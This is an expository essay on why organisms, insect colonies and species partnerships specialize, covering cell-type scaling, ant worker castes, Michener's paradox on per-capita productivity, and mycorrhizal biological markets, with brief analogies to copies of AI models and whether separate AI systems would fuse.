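The models also mostly assume that group members share the same interests. Selection can favor a helper cell that has no offspring of its own only because the cell it helps carries the same genes, which is why Yanni and colleagues use clonal groups. In simulations in *Relatedness and the evolution of mechanisms to divide labor in microorganisms* (2021), selection favored division of labor in fewer cases and with fewer helpers when relatedness was lower. Cooper and West similarly conclude that division of labor usually needs low conflict within the group as well as a gain in efficiency. In vertebrates,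 whose group members are often not close kin, *Fitness drivers of division of labor in vertebrates* (2026) finds that it depends on direct survival benefits that members share fairly evenly.

Goldsby and colleagues found that under high switching costs many organisms lost the ability to perform tasks on their own. In one case Goldsby later described, a colony could perform seven kinds of task, while a member placed alone could perform one. They suggest that switching costs may drive major transitions. Specialization did make the members dependent on each other, which is one of the two conditions West and colleagues set for a major transition. But the other condition, an absence of conflict, was there from the outset, because the researchers had set up the groups as clones that reproduced as groups. This limits what the experiments can show about fusion.

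### The same sums for separate traders

The arithmetic of accelerating returns also applies to producers that are not parts of one body. Suppose two independent workshops each need two goods, and the value of a bundle to its owner is the amount of one good times the amount of the other. Each has one unit of effort, and a = 2. Working alone, each makes 0.25 of both goods, worth 0.0625. If each makes one good and they swap halves, both end up with 0.5 of each good, worth 0.25. Trade makes them four times better off, the same ratio as between specialist and generalist cells. With a = 0.5, each workshop's bundle would be worth 0.5 if it worked alone and only 0.25 if it traded, so both should stay generalists, as the cells should.

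The workshops in this example are identical. An article on Econlib, an online economics library, argues that even people who were exact copies would end up trading, because the gains from specializing do not depend on differences between them. Smith treated exchange as the cause of specialization, writing that the power of exchanging "gives occasion to the division of labour" (reprinted in Econlib's *Definitions and Basics*). On his account, people specialize only as far as they can trade away their surplus.

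But trade has to be reliable. If one workshop hands over half its output and the other keeps everything, the honest one ends up with 0.5 of one good and none of the other. That bundle is worth nothing, while working alone would have given it a bundle worth 0.0625. The cheat's bundle is worth 0.5. Merging the workshops under one owner would remove the temptation to cheat, but an enforceable contract or the prospect of losing a regular customer might too.

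Some exchanges require the parties to be physically joined. *Modeling functional specialization of a cell colony* (2018) describes a model by Ispolatov and colleagues in which cells that make two chemicals can each specialize in one and exchange them, but only while stuck together. Stickiness evolves because the cells gain from the exchange. Firms can ship their goods and AI systems can send their outputs over a network, so this reason for joining is much weaker for them.

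The division of labor between germ and soma is harder to turn into a trade. The helpers in the four-cell ring raise the group's fitness even when returns diminish, but all the offspring belong to the reproducers, which cannot compensate the helpers with offspring. Yanni and colleagues say their approach extends to other systems only if the group's total output is all that matters. Independent producers in the helpers' position would refuse the arrangement unless the others compensated them, which is easy when the output is money.

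## Larger groups and more specialized parts

The two-cell and four-cell models hold group size fixed. Real bodies range from a handful of cells to about 100 trillion in a human, and larger bodies usually contain more kinds of specialized cell. Biologists call this pattern the size–complexity rule, where "complexity" means the number of different kinds of part, such as cell types in a body or worker castes in an ant colony.

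In 1988, the biologist John Tyler Bonner argued that selection for efficiency should favor more division of labor inside organisms, so that they would come to perform more functions over the history of life. Functions are hard to count, so he used the number of cell types instead, as *Parts as proxies* describes. In *The Size-Complexity Rule*, Bonner (2004) granted that the rule is rougher than other rules about size, but thought it held for all living organisms and for societies. He also thought that an organism must become more complex as it grows, but can become more complex without growing.

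Bell and Mooers (1997), in *Size and complexity among multicellular organisms*, estimated the number of cell types in a wide range of species and found that it rises with size even after allowing for shared ancestry. Related species tend to inherit similar sizes and numbers of cell types, so treating each species as independent evidence would make the relationship look better supported than it is. Size still leaves a lot unexplained. At a given size, animals have more cell types than plants, and brown algae have fewer than either.

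### Cell types accumulate slowly

Using counts of both cells and cell types for 126 species, Fisher, Shik and Boomsma (2020) found in *The evolution of multicellular complexity* that the number of types grows roughly as the number of cells raised to the power 0.11. An organism with ten times as many cells therefore has only about 1.3 times as many types, and doubling the number of types requires about 550 times as many cells.

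The curve also flattens, with an exponent of 0.21 below about 63,000 cells and 0.07 above that. Among the larger species, cell number explained only 15% of the variation in cell types. The rainbow trout has an estimated 116 types, while one fern in the data has five. Habitat probably accounts for some of the remaining variation. Land species averaged 25 cell types and aquatic species 8, although the land species were not significantly larger. One possible reason is that land organisms need stems or skeletons to hold themselves up, while water partly supports aquatic ones. *Organismal size, metabolism and the evolution of complexity in metazoans* also reports that size and cell types are linked between the major groups of animals but not within closely related taxa.

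Semrau (2022), in *Why isn't each cell its own cell type?*, explains the slow growth with diminishing returns. A new cell type has a cost, for instance because fewer cells remain for each of the existing jobs, and it has a benefit. Both grow with the size of the organism. But late-evolving types tend to be refinements of existing ones, so Semrau assumes that each type already present cuts the benefit of the next by a constant factor. Suppose that factor is 2, and that in a body with ten times as many cells the ratio of benefit to cost is twice as high. Then one extra type becomes worthwhile with every tenfold increase in cells. In general,

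K = A + B log₁₀ N,

where K is the number of cell types, N is the number of cells, and A and B are constants. Semrau's estimates of B are between 1.1 and 1.3, so the real data are close to the example. The formula fits about as well as Fisher, Shik and Boomsma's two-part curve, but it describes the middle of very scattered data. It gives a typical species with as many cells as a human fewer than 20 types, and humans have more than 200. Semrau also concedes that confirming the assumption about benefits would take direct measurements of fitness.

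Bell and Mooers also compared bodies with ecological communities, in which species divide up resources by competing. They found that the number of species rises faster with size than the number of cell types does. They attributed this to a single specialized cell being useless in a large body, because all the other cells have to share what it makes. If they are right, fused units specialize less finely than separate ones. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the species in a community mostly don't produce things for each other.

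### Why a larger group might specialize more

In 1999, the biologist Andrew Bourke applied the rule to insect colonies with an argument about reproduction. In a colony of ten, a worker has a fair chance of succeeding the queen, so the worker benefits from staying fertile. In a colony of ten thousand, that chance is negligible, and a worker loses little by giving up her fertility. The queen of the larger colony also has to lay far more eggs. *Colony size predicts division of labour in attine ants* (Ferguson-Gow, Sumner and colleagues, 2014), which Bourke co-wrote, adds a feedback loop in which specialization lets the colony grow further, and growth favors more specialization.

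*Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants* (Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why larger colonies would favor specialization among the workers themselves. A larger colony has more tasks to fill. For example, moving food and waste around a nest of a million ants may be harder than around a nest of fifty. A larger colony can also maintain the right ratio of specialists more reliably.

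The second reason is statistical. Suppose a colony does best with 5% soldiers, and each member independently becomes a soldier with probability 0.05. A colony of n members then has 0.05n soldiers on average, with a standard deviation of √(n × 0.05 × 0.95). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative spread, which is how far a colony typically strays from its ideal number of soldiers, as a fraction of that number.

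| Colony size | Average number of soldiers | Relative spread | Chance of having no soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 97% | 36% |
| 200 | 10 | 31% | 0.004% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 10% | practically zero |

If each member of a colony independently has a 5% chance of becoming a soldier, more than a third of colonies of 20 have no soldiers, and about a quarter have two or more. A colony of 2,000 has between 80 and 120 soldiers about 96% of the time. A small colony might therefore do better with generalists, who can all fight when needed, even if specialists are better at every task.

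For rare roles, the relative spread is close to one divided by the square root of the product of group size and the share of members in the role. A role that needs 0.5% of the members is as reliable in a group of 20,000 as a 5% role is in a group of 2,000. Larger groups can therefore support rarer specialists, provided that specializing is worthwhile, for example because returns to effort accelerate. This holds even if larger groups don't produce more per member.

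The calculation assumes that members take their roles by chance, but a company can assign roles to its copies of an AI model. It can have exactly one reviewer in a team of 20 and start another copy if it loses that one, so this argument gives the company little reason to want a larger team.

### Worker castes in 794 ant species

Biologists already knew that ant species with larger colonies have more worker castes. Large colonies might favor castes, castes might allow colonies to grow, or something else might favor both. In fungus-farming ants, Ferguson-Gow and colleagues found that colony size correlated with variation in worker size and with the size gap between queens and workers. They found no significant effect of climate. But they had complete data for only 19 species and did not establish whether larger colonies or specialization came first.

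Bell-Roberts and colleagues collected data on 794 species. They counted only physical castes, meaning types of worker whose bodies become permanently different during development. Species had one to four castes, and 76% had just one. Colonies ranged from 7 workers to 14.75 million, with a median of 300. They also recorded how many males each queen mates with, because that number is correlated with colony size and could be the real cause of differences in the number of castes.

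They tested cause and effect with phylogenetic path analysis, which compares diagrams of which trait influences which, taking account of the species' family tree. Of four diagrams, the data from 94 species favored the one in which colony size directly affects the number of castes and mating frequency does not. They also used transition rate analysis, which estimates how often lineages switched from one state to another. Among 436 species, divided into those with colonies of up to 300 workers and those with larger colonies, multiple castes had evolved only in lineages with large colonies.

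The third method, ancestral state reconstruction, estimates the traits of extinct ancestors. It estimates that ancestors of species that went on to evolve multiple castes had colonies of about 1,025 workers, while ancestors of species that kept one caste had about 282. The 95% intervals are wide (137 to 9,065 and 40 to 1,591, respectively) and overlap over most of their range. Even so, the probability that the ancestors of multiple-caste species had the smaller colonies was below 1%. This is possible if the two estimates are positively correlated, which would make their difference more certain than either estimate alone.

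The agreement of three methods adds some support, but all three used the same collection of species, so they are not independent confirmations. The analysis also did not fully rule out a role for mating frequency. When it grouped species into mating categories instead of using numerical mating frequencies, the best diagram included a direct effect of multiple mating on castes, though that effect could have been zero.

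The results for body size are less consistent. Workers of a single caste can still differ in size, and there is some evidence that large and small ones do different jobs. Bell-Roberts and colleagues measured the heads of 1,064 workers from 152 species. Across species in general, larger colonies had workers that varied more in size, and two of the three best-supported causal diagrams had colony size as the cause. But among species with a single caste, which make up three quarters of ant species, variation in worker size came first and larger colonies followed. This fits the idea that specialization can make growth possible, which is the other half of the feedback loop.

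Bees and wasps are another exception. No vespine wasp species appears to have multiple worker castes, and biologists have found two worker castes in bees only among some stingless species. The reason might be a powerful sting or the limits that wings place on body size, but there are too few independent cases to test this statistically. It is also unclear why some ants have large colonies. In the University of Oulu's *Larger ant colonies drive the evolution of worker castes* (2024), Philip Downing, a co-author of the study, suggests looking at predators, climate and parasites.

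### Queens and workers

*Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers* (Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question for reproduction, using 543 ant species. It distinguishes what workers are physically able to do from what they actually do. In 42% of species the workers are completely sterile. In another 47% they cannot mate but can lay unfertilized eggs, which in ants develop into males. Yet in 95% of the species with data, workers produce no offspring while the colony is functioning normally with its queen.

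The three methods gave a more mixed answer this time:

- Transition rate analysis of 124 species found that workers more often lose the ability to mate in lineages with large colonies. It found no effect in the other direction, and no link between colony size and complete sterility.
- Path analysis of 44 species found influence both ways, with large colonies favoring the loss of workers' reproductive ability and that loss favoring larger colonies.
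- Ancestral state reconstruction pointed toward larger colonies in lineages whose workers lost reproductive ability, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Queens can also be much larger than workers. In the driver ant *Dorylus nigricans*, the queen's head is seven times as wide as the smallest workers', which implies about 350 times the body volume. Here too, path analysis and transition rate analysis, each of fewer than 50 species, favored colony size as the cause of the size difference, and the reconstruction did not reach significance. Turner and colleagues overstate the evidence when they call their conclusions robust to all three methods.

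In *Innovation in ant larval feeding*, Matte and LeBoeuf (2025) measured the gap between queens and workers in 392 species. They also studied how adults feed larvae, since feeding typically decides whether a larva becomes a queen or a worker. According to Turner and colleagues, they could not determine whether colony size or the gap came first. Overall, the case that colony size drives specialization is fairly good for worker castes and weaker for reproduction.

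### Clones and gatherings

Besides size, the way a group forms affects how far it specializes. Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, compared 168 species by how their groups form. In 149 species, cells stay with their parent cell after division, which makes the group a clone. In the other 19, separate cells gather, so the group may not be a clone.

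Nine of the 12 clonal lineages had become permanently multicellular, compared with none of the five lineages whose cells gather to form groups. If the nine had been picked at random from all 17 lineages, there would be less than a 1% chance of including none of those five. Species with clonal groups also had about six times as many cell types as species whose cells gather, and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells.

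The larger size of the clonal groups seems to explain some, but not all, of why they have more cell types. They had about 100 times as many cells on average, though with so few gathering lineages the difference was not statistically significant. Even with the steeper of the two exponents from the later study, 0.21, a hundredfold increase in cells would multiply the number of types by only about 2.6. This check is rough because the exponent comes from largely the same species. The rest of the gap is likely due to the identical interests of cells in a clone. The cells also share a developmental history, which may make them easier to coordinate.

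Clones vary a lot in complexity too. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin, 2024) tested whether conflict could be the reason. Mutations arise as a clone's cells divide, and a mutant line may spread at the body's expense, as in cancer. Some species limit the damage by setting aside their germ cells early. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* does this after four cell divisions, so later mutations in the rest of its body aren't passed on to its offspring. Species that set aside their germ cells early had more cell types for a given number of cells.

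Another safeguard, starting every generation from a single cell, made no difference to the number of cells or cell types. Early separation also seems to have evolved only once in animals, and animals supplied most of the correlation, so the evidence rests on few independent events. Howe and colleagues leave open whether less conflict explains the correlation or whether early separation allows development to be more flexible.

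### Extra roles come after fusion

Bell-Roberts and colleagues state the hypothesis for lineages that have already undergone a major transition, and the ant evidence cannot test it at earlier stages. Every species they compared inherited colony life from a common ancestor. Turner and colleagues' reconstruction suggests that this ancestor's workers could probably mate and reproduce but did not do so while a queen was present. Its colonies already divided reproduction from other work before the later differences in size and caste evolved. Comparing its descendants can help explain why leafcutter ants have several kinds of worker, but not why solitary wasps started living together. Turner and colleagues list as an open question whether group size plays a similar role in insects that have not gone through a major transition.

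The AI equivalent would be a developer that runs more copies of its model and benefits from giving them more distinct roles. The rule gives no reason why two developers' systems would come to pursue the same goals, however large either grows.

Specialized parts are also a poor sign that fusion has happened. Fisher, Cornwallis and West note that the slime mold *Dictyostelium purpureum* and the alga *Volvox carteri* have the same number of cell types, including sterile cells, but only the slime mold's cells can live on their own. Most ant species have only one worker caste, and colonies can survive the loss of specialization. Turner and colleagues estimate that complete worker sterility evolved about 17 times in ants and disappeared about 20 times, in lineages that still live in colonies.

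## Output per member as insect colonies grow

In the best-known comparison of small and large insect colonies, output per member fell with colony size in most species. One might expect it to rise, since ant species with larger colonies tend to have more worker castes. Charles Michener (1964), in *Reproductive efficiency in relation to colony size in hymenopterous societies*, combined nest censuses from 18 species of ants, bees and wasps. He usually measured output as the number of young in the nest or the number of cells holding them. In every species, colonies with more females had more young, but output per female (per-capita productivity) fell with colony size in all but two species, a bee without a worker caste and a bumblebee. In species whose females sometimes nest alone, the lone females had the most young per head.

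If females raise the most young alone or in small groups, those that join large colonies should leave fewer descendants, and large colonies should disappear. Yet some ant colonies have millions of members, a puzzle biologists call Michener's paradox. It is also a problem for the forecast that gains from size will lead AI systems to fuse, because insect colonies are a standard example of units that fused, and Michener's figures imply that they became less efficient as they grew.

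### Why join a group that produces less per head?

One answer is that larger groups are more likely to survive. *Predictors of nest growth* (Grinsted and Field, 2018) reports that more than 90% of nests founded by a single female fail in the paper wasp *Polistes dominula*. Suppose a lone female raises 10 young if her nest survives, and one nest in ten survives. Her expected output is 1. If a group of five raises 25 young when its nest survives, and 60% of such nests survive, its expected output is 15, or 3 per female. The group's expected output per female is three times the lone female's, even though surviving groups raise half as many young per female as surviving lone females. Michener's censuses covered only colonies that were still alive, so they could not show this advantage.

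Survival is better in larger groups partly because one member can guard the nest while others forage. If a female dies before her young mature, the rest of the group can also finish raising them, whereas all of a lone female's work would be lost.

Larger groups also have steadier output per member, for the same statistical reason that large ant colonies have a steadier share of soldiers. If foragers succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of food per head in a group of 25 is a fifth of a lone forager's. The average stays the same, but the steadier supply helps if a few bad days in a row can starve the brood.

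Kin selection does not resolve the paradox by itself. Even among full siblings, a female gains from staying only if she adds more young to her mother's nest than she could raise alone, and Michener's figures imply that she adds fewer. Kin selection can therefore favor staying only if some other advantage, such as better survival, makes up for the lost output.

### What the counts missed

Jeanne, Loope and colleagues (2022), in *Five decades of misunderstanding in the social Hymenoptera*, doubt that output per member usually falls as colonies grow. Hymenoptera is the insect order that includes ants, bees and wasps. They define efficiency as everything a colony produces divided by everything it puts in over the same period. A count of the young in a nest on the day someone collects it can be a poor substitute for this measure.

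They illustrate this with an imaginary species in which each worker brings home enough food to rear two young or maintain two adults. A small colony with 50 workers has 100 young, or 2 per worker. A larger, more mature colony has 200 workers, 350 young, and 50 adult males and future queens, which eat but do no work. Each worker still feeds 2 dependents, but counting only the young gives 350/200 = 1.75 per worker, which looks like a loss of efficiency. If the researcher also mistakes 25 of the future queens for workers, the figure falls to about 1.56.

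Several of Michener's sources had other problems:

- **Timing.** A swarm of the tropical wasp *Polybia* can lose half its adults before its first new workers emerge, while the brood keeps accumulating. Of two identical swarms, the one collected later has fewer adults and more young, so the smaller colony appears more efficient.
- **Stored food.** Honeybee colonies of 60,000 stored 1.54 times as much honey per bee as colonies of 15,000, but Michener measured honeybee output by counting brood cells.
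- **Experimental design.** In one laboratory study, groups of 5 to 320 ant workers each had the same 50 larvae to rear. Output per worker had to fall in the largest groups because they ran out of larvae, as Michener acknowledged.

Counting young also treats a tiny egg and a full-grown pupa as equal. In a field experiment on fire ants, larger colonies produced fewer new workers per worker each day, but the mass of new workers per worker did not fall. Jeanne and colleagues found 28 data sets that gave both the number and the mass of the brood. In 26 of them, larger colonies did better when output was measured by mass.

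Michener's most complete data came from Morgan Webb, who followed bumblebee colonies through most of their cycle and marked all the workers, males and queens they produced. In these colonies, output per worker rose with colony size, by about 0.11 males and queens per worker for every 10 additional workers.

Jeanne and colleagues conclude that none of Michener's 14 data sets is compelling evidence of falling efficiency. The data sets don't prove that efficiency held steady either, because nobody can correct the old censuses for what they left out.

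### What 215 better data sets show

To test the idea properly, they collected 215 data sets from 80 species. They left out failed colonies, compared colonies at the same stage of development, and required at least seven colonies per data set. They sorted the results by whether output per head rose or fell with colony size:

| Species | Rose | No clear effect | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger colonies (honeybees, bumblebees, yellowjackets, swarm-founding wasps, ants) | 12 | 42 | 16 |
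| Smaller colonies (sweat bees and some other bees, independent-founding paper wasps) | 18 | 71 | 56 |

Independent-founding wasps start a nest alone or in a small group of females, without a swarm of workers. In the species with larger colonies, output per member rises with colony size about as often as it falls. In the others, it falls three times as often as it rises.

A small study can easily find no clear effect of colony size even when output per head really declines. *Sexual Offspring Production by Acorn Ant Temnothorax crassispinus Colonies* (2024), for example, reports no correlation between colony size and output per head, but its tests had only a 28% to 58% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size.

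A meta-analysis reduces this problem by combining studies and giving more weight to the precise ones. Jeanne and colleagues ran two, using 163 of the data sets. The first covered 109 data sets from 49 species and estimated the exponent k in

output ∝ (colony size)ᵏ.

If k is 1, output per head stays the same as a colony grows, and if k is below 1, it falls. The overall estimate of k was 0.95, which means that a colony twice as large produces 1.93 times as much, a loss of about 3% per head. The difference from 1 was not statistically significant. For the species with larger colonies, the estimate was 0.99.

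The second meta-analysis compared lone females with groups in 24 species that have small colonies. Groups tended to produce less per head, but again the overall effect was not significant.

The 95% confidence interval for the exponent in the larger-colony species runs from 0.89 to 1.10. At the lower end, a colony ten times as large would produce 22% less per head, and at the upper end 26% more. Species also differed by more than chance would explain, so some have real gains or losses that don't show in the average. The results are good evidence against a general and steep decline, but they give little support to increasing returns, because the estimated exponent of 0.99 is almost exactly the 1 expected under constant returns.

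Ants with small colonies remain a partial exception. Kramer, Scharf and Foitzik (2014), in *The role of per-capita productivity in the evolution of small colony sizes*, found that output per head fell with colony size in six of eight species that nest in small cavities. They suggest this happens because foragers have to travel farther as a colony grows. In one species, colonies that spread over several nests avoided the decline. Jeanne and colleagues reanalyzed the data without colonies that had lost their queen, which raised the exponent by about 0.1 on average and weakened the decline but did not eliminate it.

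The review also acknowledges that few of the studies it covers set out to measure efficiency, and that many still relied on counts. Better measurements might well raise the estimates, but nobody has made enough of them to know.

### Paper wasps and sweat bees

The evidence that output per member falls as colonies grow is strongest for independent-founding paper wasps. Sweat bees (halictids) show a similar but less certain pattern. Jeanne and colleagues suspect that conflict is the cause. In both groups, several females that could all breed compete for rank, which takes time and energy away from raising young. Allodapine bees also live in small groups but fight less, and they show no such general loss. If this explanation is right, the loss comes from members' separate interests, and a group of the same size with shared interests might lose nothing.

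Grinsted and Field measured the effect of each additional member in 65 *Polistes dominula* nests in southern Spain. The groups had 2 to 12 females and had not yet produced workers. The researchers counted the cells in each nest twice, about a month apart, and used the number of cells added per day as a measure of output. They then fitted a model to predict what one more wasp would add:

- A third wasp joining a pair adds 0.11 cells a day, an increase of about 23%.
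- An eleventh wasp joining a group of ten adds 0.007 cells a day, or 0.7%.
- A twelfth wasp reduces growth by about 1%.

By these figures, a pair builds about 0.48 cells a day and a group of ten about 1.09. The nest grows more than twice as fast with ten wasps as with two, although growth per wasp falls from 0.24 to 0.11 cells a day.

The 2022 criticism could be made of cell counts, but Grinsted and Field checked 17 of the nests and found that those that grew faster had more brood, and more developed brood, when the first workers matured. The leveling off near ten wasps is less certain, because only eight nests had more than eight wasps and the evidence that the curve bends fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.098).

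Earlier studies found that wasps of a given rank work less hard in larger groups, which could explain the curve. The dominant female's egg-laying probably does not limit growth, because she can lay about 2.5 eggs a day and the fastest-growing nest added only 1.63 cells a day. Average relatedness had no detectable effect on growth.

A female in this species can leave and join another nest, so she has little reason to stay where she adds nothing. Earlier work on the same population estimated that the dominant female's benefit keeps rising with group size, while an unrelated helper's peaks at eight or nine members. Groups rarely exceed ten, which suggests that helpers' option to join other nests limits group size.

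### Gains and losses that may cancel out

A colony can lose efficiency as it grows because foragers search a larger area, more workers sit idle, or the queen cannot lay eggs fast enough. If output per member holds steady despite these losses, some other gain must offset them.

Robert Jeanne found a possible offsetting benefit of colony size in the wasp *Polybia occidentalis*, whose foragers hand water and wood pulp to nest builders. Large colonies, averaging 512 adults, did a standard amount of building in 57% of the time that small colonies of about 32 adults needed. Most of the saving came from shorter waits during handovers. Large colonies spent 45% less time on tasks that involved handovers, but only 11% less on foraging.

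The same division of labor can be a burden in a very small group. In one colony of 14 wasps, foragers kept returning with more pulp and water than the builders could use, and had to wait a long time to unload. The species apparently cannot switch to having each wasp both fetch and build. So specialization may need a certain group size before it helps, even if the specialists are no faster at their own tasks.

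Jeanne and colleagues caution that there is little evidence connecting savings like these to more young per worker.

### Energy use and brood in *Temnothorax* ants

Colonies also use energy, and their energy use per head can fall while their output per head does not rise. *Larger laboratory colonies consume proportionally less energy* (2013) describes measurements of both in the ant *Temnothorax rugatulus*. The researchers measured the colonies' respiration to estimate energy use, which rose with colony size to the power 0.78. The number of young rose with the number of workers to the power 0.49. Writing N for the number of workers,

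energy use ∝ N^0.78 and brood ∝ N^0.49.

Doubling the workers therefore multiplies energy use by 2^0.78, or about 1.72, and brood by 2^0.49, or about 1.40. The other figures follow from dividing one by the other:

| Change when the number of workers grows | 2 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | × 1.72 | × 6.0 |
| Total brood | × 1.40 | × 3.1 |
| Energy use per worker | × 0.86 | × 0.60 |
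| Brood per worker | × 0.70 | × 0.31 |
| Brood per unit of energy | × 0.82 | × 0.51 |

Each worker in the larger colony uses less energy, but the colony produces less brood per unit of energy, so calling larger colonies "more efficient" based on energy use per worker would be misleading here.

Much of the 2022 criticism applies to the brood figure. It is a count, so it ignores differences in the size of the young, and it leaves out stored food and the upkeep of adult males and queens. The colonies also lived in a laboratory, and Jeanne and colleagues warn that artificial nests can create inefficiencies. But the exponent would have to rise from 0.49 to 1 for output per member to stop declining as colonies grow. Removing queenless colonies raised the exponent by about 0.1 in the other small-colony ants. Across the larger-colony species, incomplete measures of output gave exponents about 0.2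 lower than complete ones, but the difference was not significant. Corrections of that size would leave a considerable decline in this species, though the error in a single data set could be larger than the average.

The energy measurement avoids this problem because respiration reflects the energy used in everything the ants do. *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* (2022), a white paper on why energy use often rises more slowly than size, cites experiments in which changing the size of an insect colony changed its energy use. Workers in larger colonies are also less active, which explains part of the energy saving. An idle worker saves energy but produces nothing, although she may be useful as a reserve in an emergency.

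### Why colonies can grow without increasing returns

A colony's total output and its output per member can peak at different sizes. Suppose a colony of 100 workers raises 50 new queens, and one of 1,000 workers raises 300. Output per worker falls from 0.5 to 0.3 queens, but the founding queen of the larger colony leaves six times as many daughter queens. If she can build up such a colony without too much delay or risk, selection can favor the larger size. Her workers may have no better option, especially if they are sterile. If a wasp can leave and breed elsewhere, whether selection favors staying also depends on what she could gain on another nest.

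Some models leave out this difference. *A colony-level optimization model provides a potential mechanism* (2022), which concerns the evolution of ant castes, assumes that selection favors the colony with the highest net output per member at a given size. This assumption causes no error among colonies of the same size, because the one with the highest output per member also has the highest total. But it should not be used to compare a colony of 100 members with one of 1,000.

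Growth can accelerate even when every worker is equally productive. According to *The evolution of eusociality* (2020), a queen's output in species with simple societies normally rises gradually, and often linearly, with each additional worker. Di Pietro, Oliveira and Wenseleers (2025), in *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, tested how this plays out over a whole season in the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*. They removed about 0%, 25% or 50% of the newly emerged workers from 20 nests, 12 of which survived to produce males and future queens. The number of these offspring rose in proportion to the number of workers a colony had produced, so output per worker was constant. But it rose more than proportionally with the share of daughters that stayed to help, because early helpers raise more helpers.

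Suppose each adult raises two young per round, whatever the colony's size. The first two rounds produce daughters and the third produces reproductive offspring. If no daughters stay, the foundress alone raises 2 reproductive offspring. If half stay, the colony grows from 1 adult to 2 and then 4, which raise 8 reproductive offspring. If all stay, it grows from 1 to 3 to 9, which raise 18.

The "increasing returns" in the study's title are therefore returns to the share of daughters that help. Output rose in proportion to the number of workers, so returns were constant in the usual economic sense. Whether helping spreads also depends on how many young a daughter would raise elsewhere if she left. In the study's population model, a gene for helping can spread when females mate only once, even if helpers are no better at rearing young than lone breeders, provided they help early enough in the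 season.

A large and growing colony is poor evidence of increasing returns, because a colony can grow even when output per member is constant or falling. A developer's decision to run more and more copies of its AI model is also poor evidence, because adding an agent can be worthwhile even if it contributes less than the last, as long as it earns more than it costs to run.

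## Specialization without fusion in partnerships between species

Worker castes and new cell types mostly appeared in individuals that had already fused, but specialists can also belong to different species and stay separate. The most widespread example is the partnership between plants and arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which are microscopic, grow into roots and spread threads through the soil. The fungi collect phosphorus and pass some of it to the plant, which feeds them sugars and fats. *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth* (2026) reports that about 70% of plant species take part. The fungi provide up to 80% of a plant's phosphorus, and plants give them an average of 6% of the carbon they capture. The partnership is over 400 million years old, and plants and fungi still reproduce separately.

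### Biological markets

*Biological markets* (Noë and Hammerstein, 1994) compares partnerships between species to markets with two classes of traders, each with something the other wants and can't easily get elsewhere. The theory covers cases where traders can't take the goods by force or drive competitors away, so they can compete for partners only by offering more. In models based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, an animal usually decides whether to cooperate with one given partner, whereas in a market it compares several offers.

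Their example is an imaginary snake and bird that share a nest in the desert. The snake guards the nest, and the bird lays its eggs there and shades the snake's eggs with its tail. On average, 2 of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, 4 with a short-tailed bird and 6 with a long-tailed one. The bird can breed only in a guarded nest, where it would raise 6 young if growing a tail had no effect on breeding. A short tail reduces that number by 1 and a long tail by 3, and the bird has to grow its tail before it looks for a nest.

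If there is only one bird, the snake does better to accept it whatever its tail, so the bird grows a short one. If two birds want the same place, the snake takes the one with the longer tail and picks at random if they are equal. Each bird's average payoff is then:

| | Other bird has a short tail | Other bird has a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Short tail | 6 × 1/2 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| Long tail | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 × 1/2 − 3 = 0 |

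Each bird does better with a long tail whatever the other does, so both grow one. The snake now gets 6 instead of 4, while the birds average 0, the same as if they had never tried to breed. Competition has made the birds supply more without any contract or punishment, and has shifted the gains to the snake, which is in short supply.

In larger markets, offering the minimum stops being stable once the ratio of suppliers to choosers exceeds roughly (x − cₗ)/(x − cₕ), where x is the value to a supplier of being chosen, and cₗ and cₕ are what a supplier gives up by making a low or a high offer. If x is 6, cₗ is 1 and cₕ is 3, the threshold is 5/3, or five suppliers for every three choosers. This holds only if choosers can easily compare offers. Otherwise they may accept the first one they find, and low offers can persist even with a large surplus of suppliers.

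Ants and the insects that feed them show some of these effects. Certain caterpillars secrete nectar for ants, which protect them from enemies. Noë and Hammerstein cite an experiment in which a caterpillar produced more nectar when the number of ants attending it rose from one to two, and less when there were many. In another, ants that had been tending sap-sucking insects for their sugary waste began eating them when the researcher offered a better source of sugar, which made the insects more valuable to the ants as food than as sugar suppliers.

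Noë and Hammerstein left cheating out of their model. They think cheating matters little in most cooperative systems, but they concede that this may be because cheating destroyed most of the systems where it mattered more.

### Why species would specialize and trade

Market theory explains the terms of trade better than it explains why partners specialize. To explain specialization, the ecologists Mark Schwartz and Jason Hoeksema turned in 1998 to comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should produce whatever requires it to give up the least of other output. A species can gain from trade even if its partner is better at collecting both resources. Schwartz told Science News (1998) that the one real constraint is that a species can't be "equally bad at making everything."

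The theory also predicts that trade should stop when the gains disappear, and mycorrhizal partnerships do decline in phosphorus-rich soil. Hoeksema and Schwartz (2003), in *Expanding comparative-advantage biological market models*, added that the gain also depends on how much each partner needs of each resource and on the shape of the trade-off between collecting one and collecting the other. The shape of returns matters in a similar way when cells divide tasks.

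Trade can make partners dependent even if neither was dependent at the start. *A biological market analysis of the plant-mycorrhizal symbiosis* (Wyatt, Kiers and colleagues, 2014) presents a model in which, wherever natural selection favors trade, it also favors at least one species giving up collecting a resource for itself. In the model, trade is more likely to be beneficial when individuals can trade with more partners and when the species differ more in which resources they collect well.

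A partner might also create dependence to keep the trade going. *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance* (2016) describes how trade can break down. A plant that can take up plenty of phosphorus itself sends the fungus less carbon, the fungus then sends less phosphorus, and the plant cuts its carbon again. In the model, a fungus can prevent this collapse by reducing the plant's own uptake. So a lasting exchange doesn't prove that both partners are better off than if they had kept their other options.

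### Testing for reciprocal rewards

A fungus would seem to do better by taking a plant's sugar without giving phosphorus in return. In *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis*, Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues (2011) tested whether partners that supply more also receive more. They used isotopes, traceable forms of an element, to follow carbon from plant to fungus and phosphorus from fungus to plant. MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi* describes the experiments in detail.

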